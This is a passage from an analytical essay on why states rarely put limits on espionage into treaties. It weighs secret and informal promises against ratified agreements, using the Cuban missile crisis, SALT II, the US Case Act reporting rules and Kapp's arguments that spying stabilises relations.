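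This can happen even when a government is really trying to comply. Suppose that after the treaty its agencies cut their forbidden operations from 20 a year to 5, and that each operation has a 10 percent chance of becoming public. The chance of at least one exposure in a year falls from about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰) to about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). The government can still expect a public breach every two or three years, and outsiders will probably read each one as proof of bad faith.

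Because the treaty is public, exposure is awkward and the parties' reputations are at stake, so a state that suffers more theft than it commits has reason to want that publicity. The third difficulty mainly deters governments that expect to be caught, or that want to remain free to overlook theft they detect.

### Denying the act and denying the promise

A government can deny that it carried out a particular operation, or deny that it ever promised to refrain. The removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey was visible, but Washington denied having promised it. In 2015, by contrast, both presidents announced the promise, and either government could still deny any alleged theft.

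| | Public promise | Secret promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible act** | Missile treaties: each side can count the other's launchers | The Jupiters: the withdrawal is visible, the promise deniable |
| **Hidden act** | The 2015 pledge: the promise is on record, each theft deniable | A private assurance about spying: both deniable |

In the earlier inequality, g ≤ q(V + R), denying the act lowers q, the chance of convincing exposure, and denying the promise lowers R, the reputational stake. Both are lower for a private assurance about spying, because a state can deny both the spying and the assurance. That leaves V, the value each party places on continued cooperation, to restrain them, but V has little effect if neither can tell when the other cheats.

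A state that denies a promise can deceive only outsiders, because its partner knows what it heard. The partner may also be able to threaten disclosure. By Robert Kennedy's account, a letter about Turkey could have ruined him, so a copy in Moscow would have given the Soviet Union some protection against American cheating. Returning the letter removed that protection. If President Kennedy had kept the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, Khrushchev could still have revealed the conversation, but it would have been his word against the president's.

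### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

The political scientist Austin Carson argues that deniability often benefits not only the state that is hiding something but also its rival. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2016) and, at greater length, *Secret Wars* (2018) examine covert intervention in limited wars. When one great power secretly joins a war and another detects it, the second can expose the first or keep quiet. Exposure would put the second under pressure at home to retaliate and make it harder for the first to back down. Keeping the matter secret makes it easier for both to avoid escalation.

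His clearest case is the Korean War. From late 1950 Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence knew, but Washington did not publicise it. The two governments had not negotiated this silence, so it was a tacit understanding in the strict sense, and it helped keep a war between two nuclear powers from becoming official.

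Carson's argument explains why a victim of spying might prefer an arrangement that lets it complain in private, because a private complaint gives the other side a chance to stop without appearing to yield. But the argument applies less strongly to espionage than to Korea. Stealing a file seldom risks nuclear war, so the victim has less reason to stay silent and may gain from embarrassing the thief.

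To keep espionage quiet, governments must also control the information about it. Deeks's *Confronting and Adapting* describes how leaks, voluntary disclosures and easier physical detection have made intelligence work more visible. Private security companies often investigate computer intrusions and may publish what they find, so a theft can become public even if both governments agree to say nothing about it.

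### When nobody believes the denial

In *Grey Is the New Black* (2018), Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue that covert action has often been an open secret, and that governments continue such operations because a denial is useful even when few people believe it. The soldiers without insignia who seized Crimea in 2014 deceived few foreign governments, but Moscow's refusal to acknowledge them created doubt about how to respond.

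The U-2 affair of May 1960 suggests why governments might give up a useful treaty to protect denials that are often implausible. After the Soviet Union shot down the American spy plane, Washington claimed that it had been doing weather research. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, but said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower had not known about the flight. Eisenhower instead took responsibility. Khrushchev demanded an apology at the Paris summit later that month, and the summit collapsed. The flight was already public, but Eisenhower's acknowledgment made it much harder for Khrushchev to treat it as the work of subordinates.

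Cormac and Aldrich's objection therefore weakens only part of the deniability argument. If everyone already knows that the great powers spy, a treaty would give up little secrecy. But it would still put an acknowledgement on paper, and a government may value not having made one even when its denials convince nobody. The objection is stronger against the idea that a government could break a promise and then deny it. Once investigators have convincingly traced a theft, the government gains little credibility by insisting that it kept its word.

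### Keeping a promise from one's own legislature

*A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (Deeks, 2017) is the most direct defence of such agreements. Deeks disputes the assumption that states mostly use secrecy to hide violations of international norms. She finds that most of the secret commitments that have come to light were consistent with the UN Charter, and that some advanced its purposes. In a summary on the Lawfare website, she mentions a 2017 agreement in which the United States and Russia barred Iranian-backed fighters from certain areas of Syria. A secret promise to spy less would usually be harmless in the same way, because nobody outside the two governments has an obvious right to have the spying continue.

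Her evidence covers only agreements that became known, and these may not be typical. Governments may release the respectable ones and keep the rest secret, making the record look better than it is, or leakers may choose the scandalous ones, making it look worse. Compliance with the Charter is also a limited test. The assurance on Turkey easily complied, yet Kennedy bargained over an ally's defences without telling it and allowed his secretary of state to mislead the Senate.

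The deception also misled people inside the American government. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022), a Pentagon study of the crisis drew the wrong conclusions because it was written without knowledge of the Turkish missile deal. An agency unaware of a private limit on spying could make a similar mistake, and might unknowingly break the limit. Leaders could avoid this by ordering the agency to stop something without explaining why, as the Air Force's role shows. But the order would itself be a record, and the officers who received it might guess the reason.

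Deeks proposes procedural protections to reduce the democratic problem. The United States already has one in the Case Act of 1972, which requires the executive to notify Congress of international agreements it concludes without the Senate's consent. The State Department's rules also require officials to put oral agreements into writing. If these rules had existed in 1962, officials would have had to put Robert Kennedy's promise in writing, unless the administration maintained that he was only giving information. A government that wants to avoid notifying Congress thus has a reason to describe its promise as something less than an agreement, which makes the promise easier to disown later.

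An unrecorded promise may also lapse when leaders change. Johnson had not been told of the secret promise when he succeeded Kennedy in November 1963. The Jupiters were already gone by then, so there was nothing left for him to do. A private promise to give up some form of spying, however, would have to be kept indefinitely. New officials who found no record of it could resume the operations in good faith, and the other side would see a betrayal. Khrushchev had worried about a change of leaders in December 1962, when he wrote that he expected the guarantee to Cuba to outlast Kennedy's time in the White House. That understanding had been set out in letters, so when an American official later asked for its precise language, a colleague could send him copies.

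## Ratification, speed and room to change the terms

A promise that only a few officials know about can lapse when they leave office. A treaty avoids this problem, because a legislature approves it in public and later governments inherit it. But that approval can be hard to get, and needing it can make an agreement slower to conclude and harder to change.

### The two-thirds rule

When all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. No president's party has held the 67 seats needed to approve one since the 1960s, so a disputed treaty needs votes from the opposition.

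The Senate nearly rejected President Carter's agreement to transfer the Panama Canal to Panama. American diplomats wanted the deal because Latin American governments uniformly opposed continued US ownership, and some eighteen heads of state came to the signing in 1977. Lipson recounts that the key treaty passed the next year by a single vote, after intense lobbying by Carter and significant amendments. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, said, "The Canal has a constituency and the treaty has no constituency." Several Latin American leaders had taken part in the negotiations, so anything that came out in the Senate debate could embarrass them too.

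A president has some say over whether to seek the Senate's consent. Carter's chief of staff, Hamilton Jordan, said on television that Carter could present the Panama accords to Congress as a treaty or as an agreement, and would decide at the proper time.

Presidents who lack the votes to ratify a treaty can try to win them with concessions on other matters. *Ratification Premium* examines two pairs of arms control cases in which the Republican president had no trouble, while the Democrat had to offer substantial concessions to key endorsers. President Obama won approval of New START, a 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, by agreeing to a major modernization of the American arsenal. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that a president with a reputation for toughness has to concede less for the same treaty. Sometimes no concession is enough. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban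 Treaty in October 1999, and Bower (2008) writes that people considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of the Clinton presidency.

The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a two-level game in a 1988 article. Each government's negotiators bargain with the other government and with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam called the range of agreements those people would approve a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

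Suppose that Washington and Beijing are negotiating a ban on stealing company secrets, and that its strictness can range from 0 to 10. A strictness of 5 would satisfy 51 senators, but it would take 7 to satisfy 67. Beijing will accept no more than 6. The two governments could settle on 5 or 6 if the Senate decided by simple majority, but the two-thirds rule for treaties leaves them without a deal. If Beijing would accept up to 8, however, the two-thirds rule helps the American negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate will reject anything below 7. A president who makes an informal promise doesn't need the Senate's approval, so he can reach agreement more easily, but he can't use this argument.

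### Approval in China

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators. A 1990 law lists the kinds that the committee must ratify, including political, border and extradition treaties, and allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to approve others. The Communist Party controls the committee, so it is hard to imagine its members publicly defeating a treaty that the leadership supports.

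The obstacle in China therefore comes earlier. Under the 1990 law, ministries submit a draft treaty to the State Council before they conclude it, and any ministry that stands to lose from it can object privately. A ban on some kind of spying would have to overcome objections from the security services that do it. American intelligence agencies can object in the same way, but a president who overrules them must still persuade the Senate.

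Treaties can also stall in Beijing after signature. China signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but had not ratified it by 2025. Most likely the leadership decided against ratifying it, since the United States had not done so either. Resistance among legislators is a much less plausible explanation.

Informality thus saves Washington more trouble than it saves Beijing. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, drawing on work by the political scientist Lisa Martin, also suggest that a foreign government may learn more about the breadth of American support from open Senate debate and consent than from an official's word. Washington would learn little from a vote in the Standing Committee, because the result is so predictable. Chinese officials who accept an informal promise from a president therefore give up a useful sign of whether his successor will keep it, while American officials who accept one from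 Beijing give up little information.

### How long treaties take

Formal agreements between the superpowers often took years. Lipson's figures come from an article by Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency in the mid-1980s. The last column below adds the time between signature and the Senate's vote.

| Treaty | Time to complete | From signature to Senate approval |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Eight years | About seven weeks |
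| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | More than three years | About eight months |
| SALT I (1972) | More than two years | About ten weeks for the treaty on missile defences |
| SALT II (1979) | Seven years | Never approved |

Most of the delay came from bargaining with the other side. If the superpowers had negotiated the same limits as political commitments, they would have saved only the weeks or months in the last column, unless the prospect of a binding text and a Senate hearing also slowed the drafting. It probably did to some extent, because lawyers define terms more carefully when a breach has legal consequences. Adelman was arguing for arms restraint without formal agreements, so he had reason to emphasise slow treaties. The delay also had some value. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) describes the cautious resolution of arms control questions as "not undesirable",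 because the safety of the superpowers and their allies was at stake.

Speed is a clearer advantage for routine cooperation, where the governments already agree and only the paperwork is left. In 1991 the United States and the European Community dropped the idea of a special treaty on competition policy because it would have been complicated and needed approval from Congress and the member states. They discussed exchanging information and meeting regularly instead. An official of the US Federal Trade Commission told Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway that the State Department clears the commission's non-binding texts by email, perhaps after changing "shall" to "intend to". An official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that many foreign agencies cannot sign binding agreements themselves, and that taking the matter to a higher level can take years.

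Informality also helps in an emergency. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missile crisis within days, and no ratified treaty could have been ready in time.

### SALT II without the Senate

SALT II capped the number of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers each superpower could keep. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. *Ratification Premium* recounts that he came close to winning approval in exchange for more defence spending, before a series of crises changed how Americans saw the Soviet Union. On 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, he asked the Senate's majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

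Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, so the State Department's March 1981 promise not to "undercut" it was awkward for his administration. In May 1982 he told reporters that the treaty "simply legitimizes an arms race" and that the parts the United States was observing had to do with monitoring. Later that month he made the promise himself, provided the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He did not specify which provisions he meant.

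Congress then endorsed the informal promise. The 1984 Defense Authorization Act called on the United States to respect its agreements on offensive nuclear arms until SALT II was due to expire in December 1985, as long as Moscow did too. Ordinary majorities in both houses supported limits that had never won two thirds of the Senate.

The promise broke down over accusations of cheating. In 1984 Reagan sent Congress a confidential report that accused the Soviet Union of violating "legal obligations and political commitments", and Lipson takes "political commitments" to mean SALT II. Moscow denied the charges and made its own. In June 1985 Reagan repeated the promise but complained that the Soviet Union was testing a second new type of intercontinental missile, the SS-X-25, when the treaty allowed only one. He said the violation could no longer be corrected and reserved the right to a proportionate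 response. Late in 1986 the United States exceeded the treaty's limits by putting into service a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, which the administration defended as a sanction for Soviet violations.

By then the treaty would have expired. The United States had stayed within the treaty's numerical limits for almost a year longer than ratification would have required, under a president who disliked them. The informal promise was easier to leave, because withdrawing from the treaty would have required six months' notice and a claim that extraordinary events had endangered the country's supreme interests. Reagan's officials still gave reasons for abandoning the promise, as they would have for a treaty.

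The case is good evidence that rivals can restrain themselves without ratifying an agreement. It is weaker evidence for promises about hidden conduct, because each superpower could count the other's launchers.

### Changing the terms and getting out

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway consider flexibility the main attraction of non-binding agreements for American officials. An Environmental Protection Agency official said her office prefers them because it often has no dedicated funding and can drop a non-binding promise if Congress cuts the budget. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers use non-binding agreements with countries they have less developed relationships with, including China and Russia, and may propose a binding agreement once trust has grown.

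An arrangement that a government can leave at any time may still last. Early in the twentieth century William Howard Taft, then Secretary of War, negotiated an agreement on who governed the cities at either end of the Panama Canal. He called it "revocable at will", but later administrations kept observing it. Others have ended abruptly. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding to avoid a vote in Congress that it expected to lose, and President Trump withdrew in 2018. Verdier argues that this freedom to leave deprives an informal promise of its force.

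Governments can also keep their freedom by writing vaguely, since the parties can later read the same words differently. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement in May 1972, hoping it would help ease tension between their countries. The text endorsed "peaceful coexistence" and rejected efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence was compatible with supporting revolutionary movements in other regions. American officials had not accepted that view, but the text made it look as if they had. Alexander George called this a "pseudoagreement". When the two governments later competed in the Middle East and Africa, each could accuse the other of violating principles they had never understood in the same way.

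Three months before the Moscow summit, Nixon had agreed to another general text, the Shanghai Communiqué with China, which worked much better. Alongside their shared principles, the two governments stated their positions separately, so readers could see where they disagreed. On Taiwan, the American statement said that the United States did not challenge the existence of one China and wanted a peaceful settlement. The communiqué prepared the way for normal diplomatic relations under Carter. The main problem with the Basic Principles Agreement was therefore that it concealed a disagreement, rather than that its language was general.

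A treaty can provide much of the same flexibility. The GATT trade agreement contains an escape clause, Article XIX, that lets a government give emergency protection to an industry disrupted by imports. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, part of SALT I, provided for a joint review every five years and allowed either party to leave on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002. SALT I also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two sides could discuss doubts about compliance. Escape and withdrawal clauses let a state suspend or leave an obligation lawfully, while an unexcused breach still damages its reputation.

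Escape clauses help less when the parties want to change the rule itself. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut each side's permitted missile defence sites from two to one. The protocol needed the Senate's approval and did not enter into force until May 1976. With a political commitment, the two leaders could have made the change effective at once.

Governments can combine the two forms. A Defense Department official described a practice of signing a binding agreement on legal matters such as liability and property rights, then adding non-binding documents for particular programmes. A rule about secrets could use the same structure, with the basic prohibition in a treaty and the list of what it protects in an informal annex. Officials could then update the list to keep up with rapid changes in AI technology. But the more of the substance the parties move into the annex,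 the less the treaty commits them to. A paper from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, concludes that neither formal nor informal arms control is necessarily best for every objective.

### How common non-binding agreements have become

Koremenos (2014) wrote in a conference paper that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested the claims about informal agreements in Lipson's article. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway have since supplied some of the missing evidence. They collected more than 3,000 non-binding agreements that the United States made over three decades, including over 800 joint statements from the White House and the State Department. Many of the others were not public. The researchers sent freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies and departments, and sued three departments to obtain records.

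Over the same period, presidents sent fewer treaties to the Senate. Clinton submitted about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about 5. Trump submitted five in his first three and a half years, and Biden three by the end of 2022. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". But executive agreements, which need no Senate vote, also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama, so the difficulty of ratification cannot fully explain the decline in binding agreements. The interviews suggest other causes, such as convenience for the agencies and the preferences of foreign partners.

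The collection cannot show exactly how fast the number of non-binding agreements has grown. Agencies kept no central register of them and may have lost a larger share of their older records than of their recent ones, which would make the increase look larger than it was. The researchers also left out oral promises and exchanges without a joint text, the forms governments would most likely use for an understanding about spying.

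The wording of the agreements can leave it unclear whether they are legally binding. The State Department advises officials to avoid language in non-binding texts that suggests a legal obligation, but 84 percent of the joint statements use the word "will" and 46 percent use the word "agreement". Governments sometimes disagree afterwards about whether a text is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In 2019 the United States considered a migration agreement with Mexico binding, but Mexico did not.

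### Reporting informal promises to Congress

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after a subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive had made without telling Congress. The original act covered only binding agreements and did not require anyone to approve them. Lipson notes that senators wanted a larger role in informal agreements, but that a majority never supported making presidents submit them for ratification.

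An amendment in force since September 2023 extends the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), an instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. The State Department must send the texts to Congress every month and publish most of them within 120 days. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to ask for the arrangement under which the United States sent detainees to El Salvador, and the State Department supplied it the next month.

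The amendment makes it harder to conceal an ordinary informal agreement, but it does not restore the Senate's veto. The administration reported its June 2026 memorandum of understanding with Iran under the same rules and needed no vote for it. The Cato Institute (2026) writes that "transparency is not the same as consent". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the amended act "only the starting point" and said that it does not replace consultation.

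Compliance has been uneven. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, covers 311 binding agreements and non-binding instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late and missed the publication deadline about half the time. The publisher of the website Lawfare has sued over late and missing publication, and in August 2026 a federal court allowed most of the case to proceed.

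The most important part of the amendment for promises about spying is its exemption for non-binding instruments that officials make under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The State Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), apply the exemption even to texts that a committee has requested. Under these regulations, officials will usually not submit a public summary of a meeting between senior leaders if they release it within 30 days.

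The original act let the president send sensitive classified agreements to the two foreign affairs committees under an injunction of secrecy (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The State Department now puts them in a classified annex for congressional leaders and the same committees.

| Promise to limit spying | Does Congress receive it under the Case Act? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
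| Classified executive agreement | Yes, in a classified annex | No |
| Classified non-binding text under the president's diplomatic authority | Yes, if significant or requested | No |
| Non-binding text under intelligence authorities | No | Only if officials release it |
| Public statement after a leaders' meeting | Usually not | Yes |
| Oral non-binding promise | Unclear | Only if someone reveals it |

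The last row is unclear because the act requires officials to write down oral international agreements but has no similar requirement for non-binding promises. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts might read the omission as deliberate.

The amendment has therefore reduced the advantage of informal agreements for most diplomacy but left it largely intact for intelligence. If a diplomat, on the president's instructions, promised in writing to stop a certain kind of theft, the State Department would probably have to report the promise. If the head of an intelligence agency made the same written promise to a foreign counterpart, the exemption would appear to cover it. A separate law requires the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether a promise to give up an activity counts as one.

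## Why espionage in particular resists a written ban

Governments also value speed, secrecy and freedom from ratification in trade and monetary policy, yet they have signed many treaties on both, including those that established the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. The general advantages of informality therefore cannot explain why states have almost no treaties on spying.

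Michael Kapp (2007), in *Spying for Peace*, looked for what sets spying apart. This is a master's thesis from the University of Chicago, so it carries less authority than a refereed article, but it collects arguments that lawyers and political scientists usually make separately. Kapp asks why states protest loudly when they catch foreign spies but have never seriously proposed to limit peacetime spying. He gives five reasons:

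1. Nobody could enforce a limit.
2. States could not count on the long run of future dealings that sustains cooperation.
3. A state that kept the rule while others broke it would suffer badly.
4. Strong states would lose more than weak ones.
5. Spying helps keep the peace, because it shows governments what their rivals intend.

### A rule that is hard to check

Enforcing a treaty is easier when outsiders can see whether its members comply. In an open democracy, Kapp argues, a press that foreigners trust can reveal whether the government is keeping its word. Elsewhere outsiders have to look for themselves, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear plants. Neither method works on an intelligence service. If a government catches no foreign agents for a year, its rival may have stopped sending them or may be hiding them better. When it catches one, it usually expels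 a diplomat or imprisons the agent, but Kapp thinks that only the loss of sensitive equipment seriously hurts the state responsible.

But states have signed treaties on weapons that are also hard to check.

| Ban | Signs a breach may leave | Who looks for them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (1963) | Fallout, shock waves, flashes | Each side, from outside the other's territory |
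| Biological weapons (1972) | Few, since a weapons laboratory can pass for a civilian one | No inspectors |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Stocks, factories, residues | International inspectors |
| Spying (hypothetical) | Often none, since a copied file stays where it was | Mainly the victim's own security service |

According to Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, the United States checked compliance with the 1963 treaty using seismic stations and aircraft outside Soviet territory. This was possible because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. The 1972 convention is a harder case for Kapp, because its members accepted a ban without any inspections. They may have thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, after a review cast doubt on their military value. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly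 went on making biological weapons. Poor enforcement therefore does not rule out a treaty, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the forbidden thing is valuable, as foreign secrets are to intelligence services.

A ban on espionage would also be harder to verify than the chemical weapons treaty. A government can let inspectors into its chemical plants without revealing much else, but inspectors who searched an intelligence service's files would see the secrets it exists to collect and protect. Spying is itself one of the best ways to check compliance, and the ban would forbid it. To learn whether Moscow had stopped recruiting agents in Washington, the United States would want a source inside Russian intelligence, and recruiting one would break the ban.

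### Survival and the price of restraint

Kapp takes his second reason from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued that self-interested parties can deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate later, as long as both expect to keep dealing with each other. Axelrod suggested making the relationship more durable, or dividing the matter into small steps so that the parties deal with each other more often. Kapp thinks neither would help with spying, because "there is no middle ground" between spying and not spying.

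This argument is the least convincing of the five. Intelligence services run many operations against many targets, so two governments could stop one kind and watch the result before stopping another. Rivals whose survival is at stake can also expect a long future together. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other, and they negotiated over missiles for decades. Kapp himself describes Soviet trust growing over that period. Rivals expect a shorter future together when war is near, but that weakens alliance treaties too.

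His third reason is stronger. Suppose two states would both prefer a world without spying. To use invented numbers, a state that refrains gains 3 if its rival also refrains, and a state that spies gains 2 if its rival refrains and nothing if its rival spies too. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps the rule. If a state loses 2 when it refrains and its rival spies, it does better to refrain when 3p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 2p, which requires p to be at least 67 percent. If it loses 20, because it might miss preparations for an attack, p has to be at least 95 percent, and a government can rarely be that sure its rival is keeping a rule when it cannot observe whether the rival is spying.

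One objection is that a state may manage well enough without spies. Herbert Scoville, whom Kapp discusses, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that published information and diplomatic contacts were by far the most useful sources of political and economic intelligence. Kapp replies that Scoville left intercepted communications out of his definition of espionage, and that closed societies publish little that outsiders can trust. A narrower version of Scoville's point still holds, because states could give up agents on foreign soil and keep their satellites and listening posts.

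They would lose something even then. Baker points out that satellites cannot see inside closed buildings or reveal what leaders intend, and India was able to hide preparations for its 1998 nuclear test because it knew when the satellites would pass. On this point, the comparison with weapons treaties supports Kapp. A state that gives up chemical weapons can deter an attack with other weapons, but a state that gives up spying would find it hard to replace a source in a rival's cabinet.

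### Strong and weak states

Rich states can spy across the world and check what they learn, while poorer ones mostly watch their neighbours. Kapp concludes that a ban would reduce every state to the same level, so strong states have no reason to accept one.

But treaties do not have to treat states equally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that the other members renounce, and strong states could likewise propose a ban on human agents that spares satellites. Kapp's argument also does not explain why weaker states, a majority in the United Nations, have not demanded a ban. Baker suggests this is because poor countries can afford human spies, though they may be unable to afford sophisticated surveillance technology. Namibia, for example, set up its first central intelligence service in the 1990s, citing terrorism, ethnic conflict and smuggling. Weak states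 would therefore also lose something from a ban, though probably less than strong ones.

Critics of the legal silence accept that it favours powerful states. Terry quotes the American law professor Matthew Waxman, who wrote that experts widely regard the United States as especially good at penetrating other countries' computer systems. Waxman thought its planners may be "reluctant to draw boundaries too tight" in case they restrict their own intelligence collection. Terry also notes that some lawyers who consider traditional espionage lawful want new rules against cyber espionage, to which Western states seem to feel more vulnerable. This suggests that a state's support for a rule depends partly on whether it expects to steal secrets or have them stolen.

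### Whether spying keeps the peace

Kapp considers his fifth reason the most important. States that do not want war benefit when their rivals know it, and a rival may trust its own spies more than any official assurance. Kapp expects that without this source of information, governments would cooperate less and misjudge each other more often.

Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) explain in *Counterintuitive* how this could lead to war. They treat war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting is destructive, so two states that both knew how a war would end could divide the disputed prize to match that outcome and avoid the damage. Their example is a hypothetical dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan.

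For example, suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. If A overestimates its chance of winning at 85 percent, it expects 75 from a war and refuses less than that, but B will concede no more than 70. They fight, although a deal would have been better for both. If A's spies bring its estimate below 80 percent, a deal is possible again. Sulmasy and Yoo infer that any rule that discourages spying makes war more likely.

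Baker focuses more on how spying supports treaties. Before negotiations, it can show a hesitant government what the other side wants and whether talks are worthwhile. Once a treaty is in force, members can stage-manage inspections or give false assurances, and spying offers an independent check. In October 2003, for example, Italy seized nuclear components bound for Libya after receiving British and American intelligence. Spying can also make up for weak inspections. If legislators refuse to let foreign inspectors in, negotiators may accept a looser system because their own intelligence services will be monitoring compliance anyway.

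Baker gives North Korea as an example of this check failing. It promised in 1994 to freeze its nuclear programme, but in October 2002 it revealed that it had a secret one. Baker thinks effective espionage might have exposed the violation years earlier, when diplomacy had a better chance. On this view, a treaty against spying would make other treaties harder to conclude.

States have already written part of this reasoning into law. Several arms control agreements let each side monitor the other with its own technology, although Baker stresses that none of them legitimises espionage. Michigan Law reports that the legal scholar Steven Ratner counts checks on treaty compliance among the kinds of spying that international law explicitly allows. Ratner's usage is broader than Baker's, but both describe written rules that authorise collecting information.

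The claim that spying stabilises relations is still only partly convincing. In the bargaining example, information can also cause the war. Suppose A steals B's defence plans, which raises A's chance of winning to 85 percent, while B still believes it is 60 percent. A now wants at least 75 percent of what is in dispute, but B will not concede more than 70. Sulmasy and Yoo quote the strategist Sun Tzu on foreknowledge, and the first benefit he names is that it lets a good general "strike and conquer".

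Some wars do not result from ignorance. Kapp cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that Britain and Nazi Germany would have fought even if each had known everything about the other, because Hitler wanted more than Britain would concede. Kapp also admits that spying builds trust only if the target's intentions are benign, nobody discovers the operation, and the spying state reads the information correctly. The Soviet Union discovered the American U-2 flight of May 1960, and a summit collapsed.

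Kapp's historical evidence also mostly concerns states that had agreed to be watched, so it does not show that governments quietly welcome theft. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 encouraged states to invite observers to military manoeuvres, and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members photograph each other's territory from the air within agreed quotas. Kapp himself accepts that a state might tolerate a rival knowing where its missiles are, but not how to build them, and he cites the severe American reaction to spies such as Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow.

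Even if spying benefits everyone, governments may refuse to ban it for another reason. Kapp writes that each state would ideally have unlimited access to other states' secrets while keeping all of its own. This wish is enough to explain why intelligence services would resist a ban, whatever the ban's effect on peace.

### Silence and consent

Sulmasy and Yoo also doubt that a convention could define what it regulated, since even specialists disagree about what "intelligence" means. But a treaty would need to define only the conduct it forbids. *Espionage in International Law* (Demarest 1996) does this in a sentence, describing espionage as the deceitful collection of information by people whom the target has not authorised, on the orders of a government or organisation hostile to or suspicious of the target. This definition covers human spies but not satellites, so drafters would have to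 choose which methods to include, but that does not make the task impossible.

They also make the familiar argument from custom, and add that critics must prove spying unlawful. *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, answers the argument from custom with a condition set by the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and drafts international law. Under the commission's draft conclusions on custom, a state's failure to react counts as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A government that does not know a file has been stolen is not in a position to react, so its silence does not count as acceptance.

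Michael Schmitt, who directed the work on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, takes the opposite view of data theft. He argues that states do it so often, and condemn it so mildly on legal grounds, that calling it a violation of sovereignty is implausible. The blog's reply is persuasive for undiscovered thefts but weaker for exposed ones, because victims can protest those and, according to Schmitt, seldom say the theft broke international law.

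Public laws give some evidence of what states are willing to claim, but the evidence comes from a narrow group of states. Canada changed its law in 2015 so that judges can authorise its intelligence service to operate abroad without regard to foreign law. Navarrete and Buchan find that most states with such laws are liberal democracies, and the six states that the *Tallinn Manual* lists are all European, so these laws cannot establish that the rest of the world consents.

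### What each reason explains

States have no explicit rule against espionage because compliance is hard to check and a state that complied alone would be in danger. Neither reason is a sufficient explanation by itself. A state that broke a ban on core political espionage, such as collecting a rival's war plans, would gain a lot with little chance of exposure, so neither a treaty nor an informal promise would hold. The stabilising value of spying is another reason not to ban it, but only for spying that collects information about intentions and military strength.

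On its own, poor enforcement explains only why there is no treaty, because an informal promise can be enough even without inspections if a government would give up little by keeping it. The unequal effects on strong and weak states likewise explain only why there is no general treaty, since two governments can agree privately on a narrower limit that suits both. When governments put little weight on the future, every form of agreement is weaker, so this does not explain why they choose one form over another.

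Kapp's reasons mostly apply to a complete ban. They do not explain why states have not written down small limits that would endanger nobody, such as leaving hospital networks alone. States' reluctance to admit to spying explains that better.

### Company secrets

Kapp restricts his argument to espionage for national security, and most of his reasons are weaker when the target is a company's secrets. Learning how a foreign firm makes turbine blades reveals almost nothing about whether its government plans a war. A state that stops stealing such secrets while its rival continues loses money and perhaps some industrial strength, but it can still see an attack coming. In the earlier calculation, its loss is closer to 2 than to 20, so it can accept a limit with much less confidence that its rival will comply.

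A ban on commercial theft would still affect countries unequally, because it favours the country whose companies have the most worth stealing, though the inequality no longer depends mainly on who has the best spies. A country trying to catch up technologically has more to lose and would probably want something in return. Terry notes that the United States has openly condemned economic cyber espionage by others while facing accusations of it itself.

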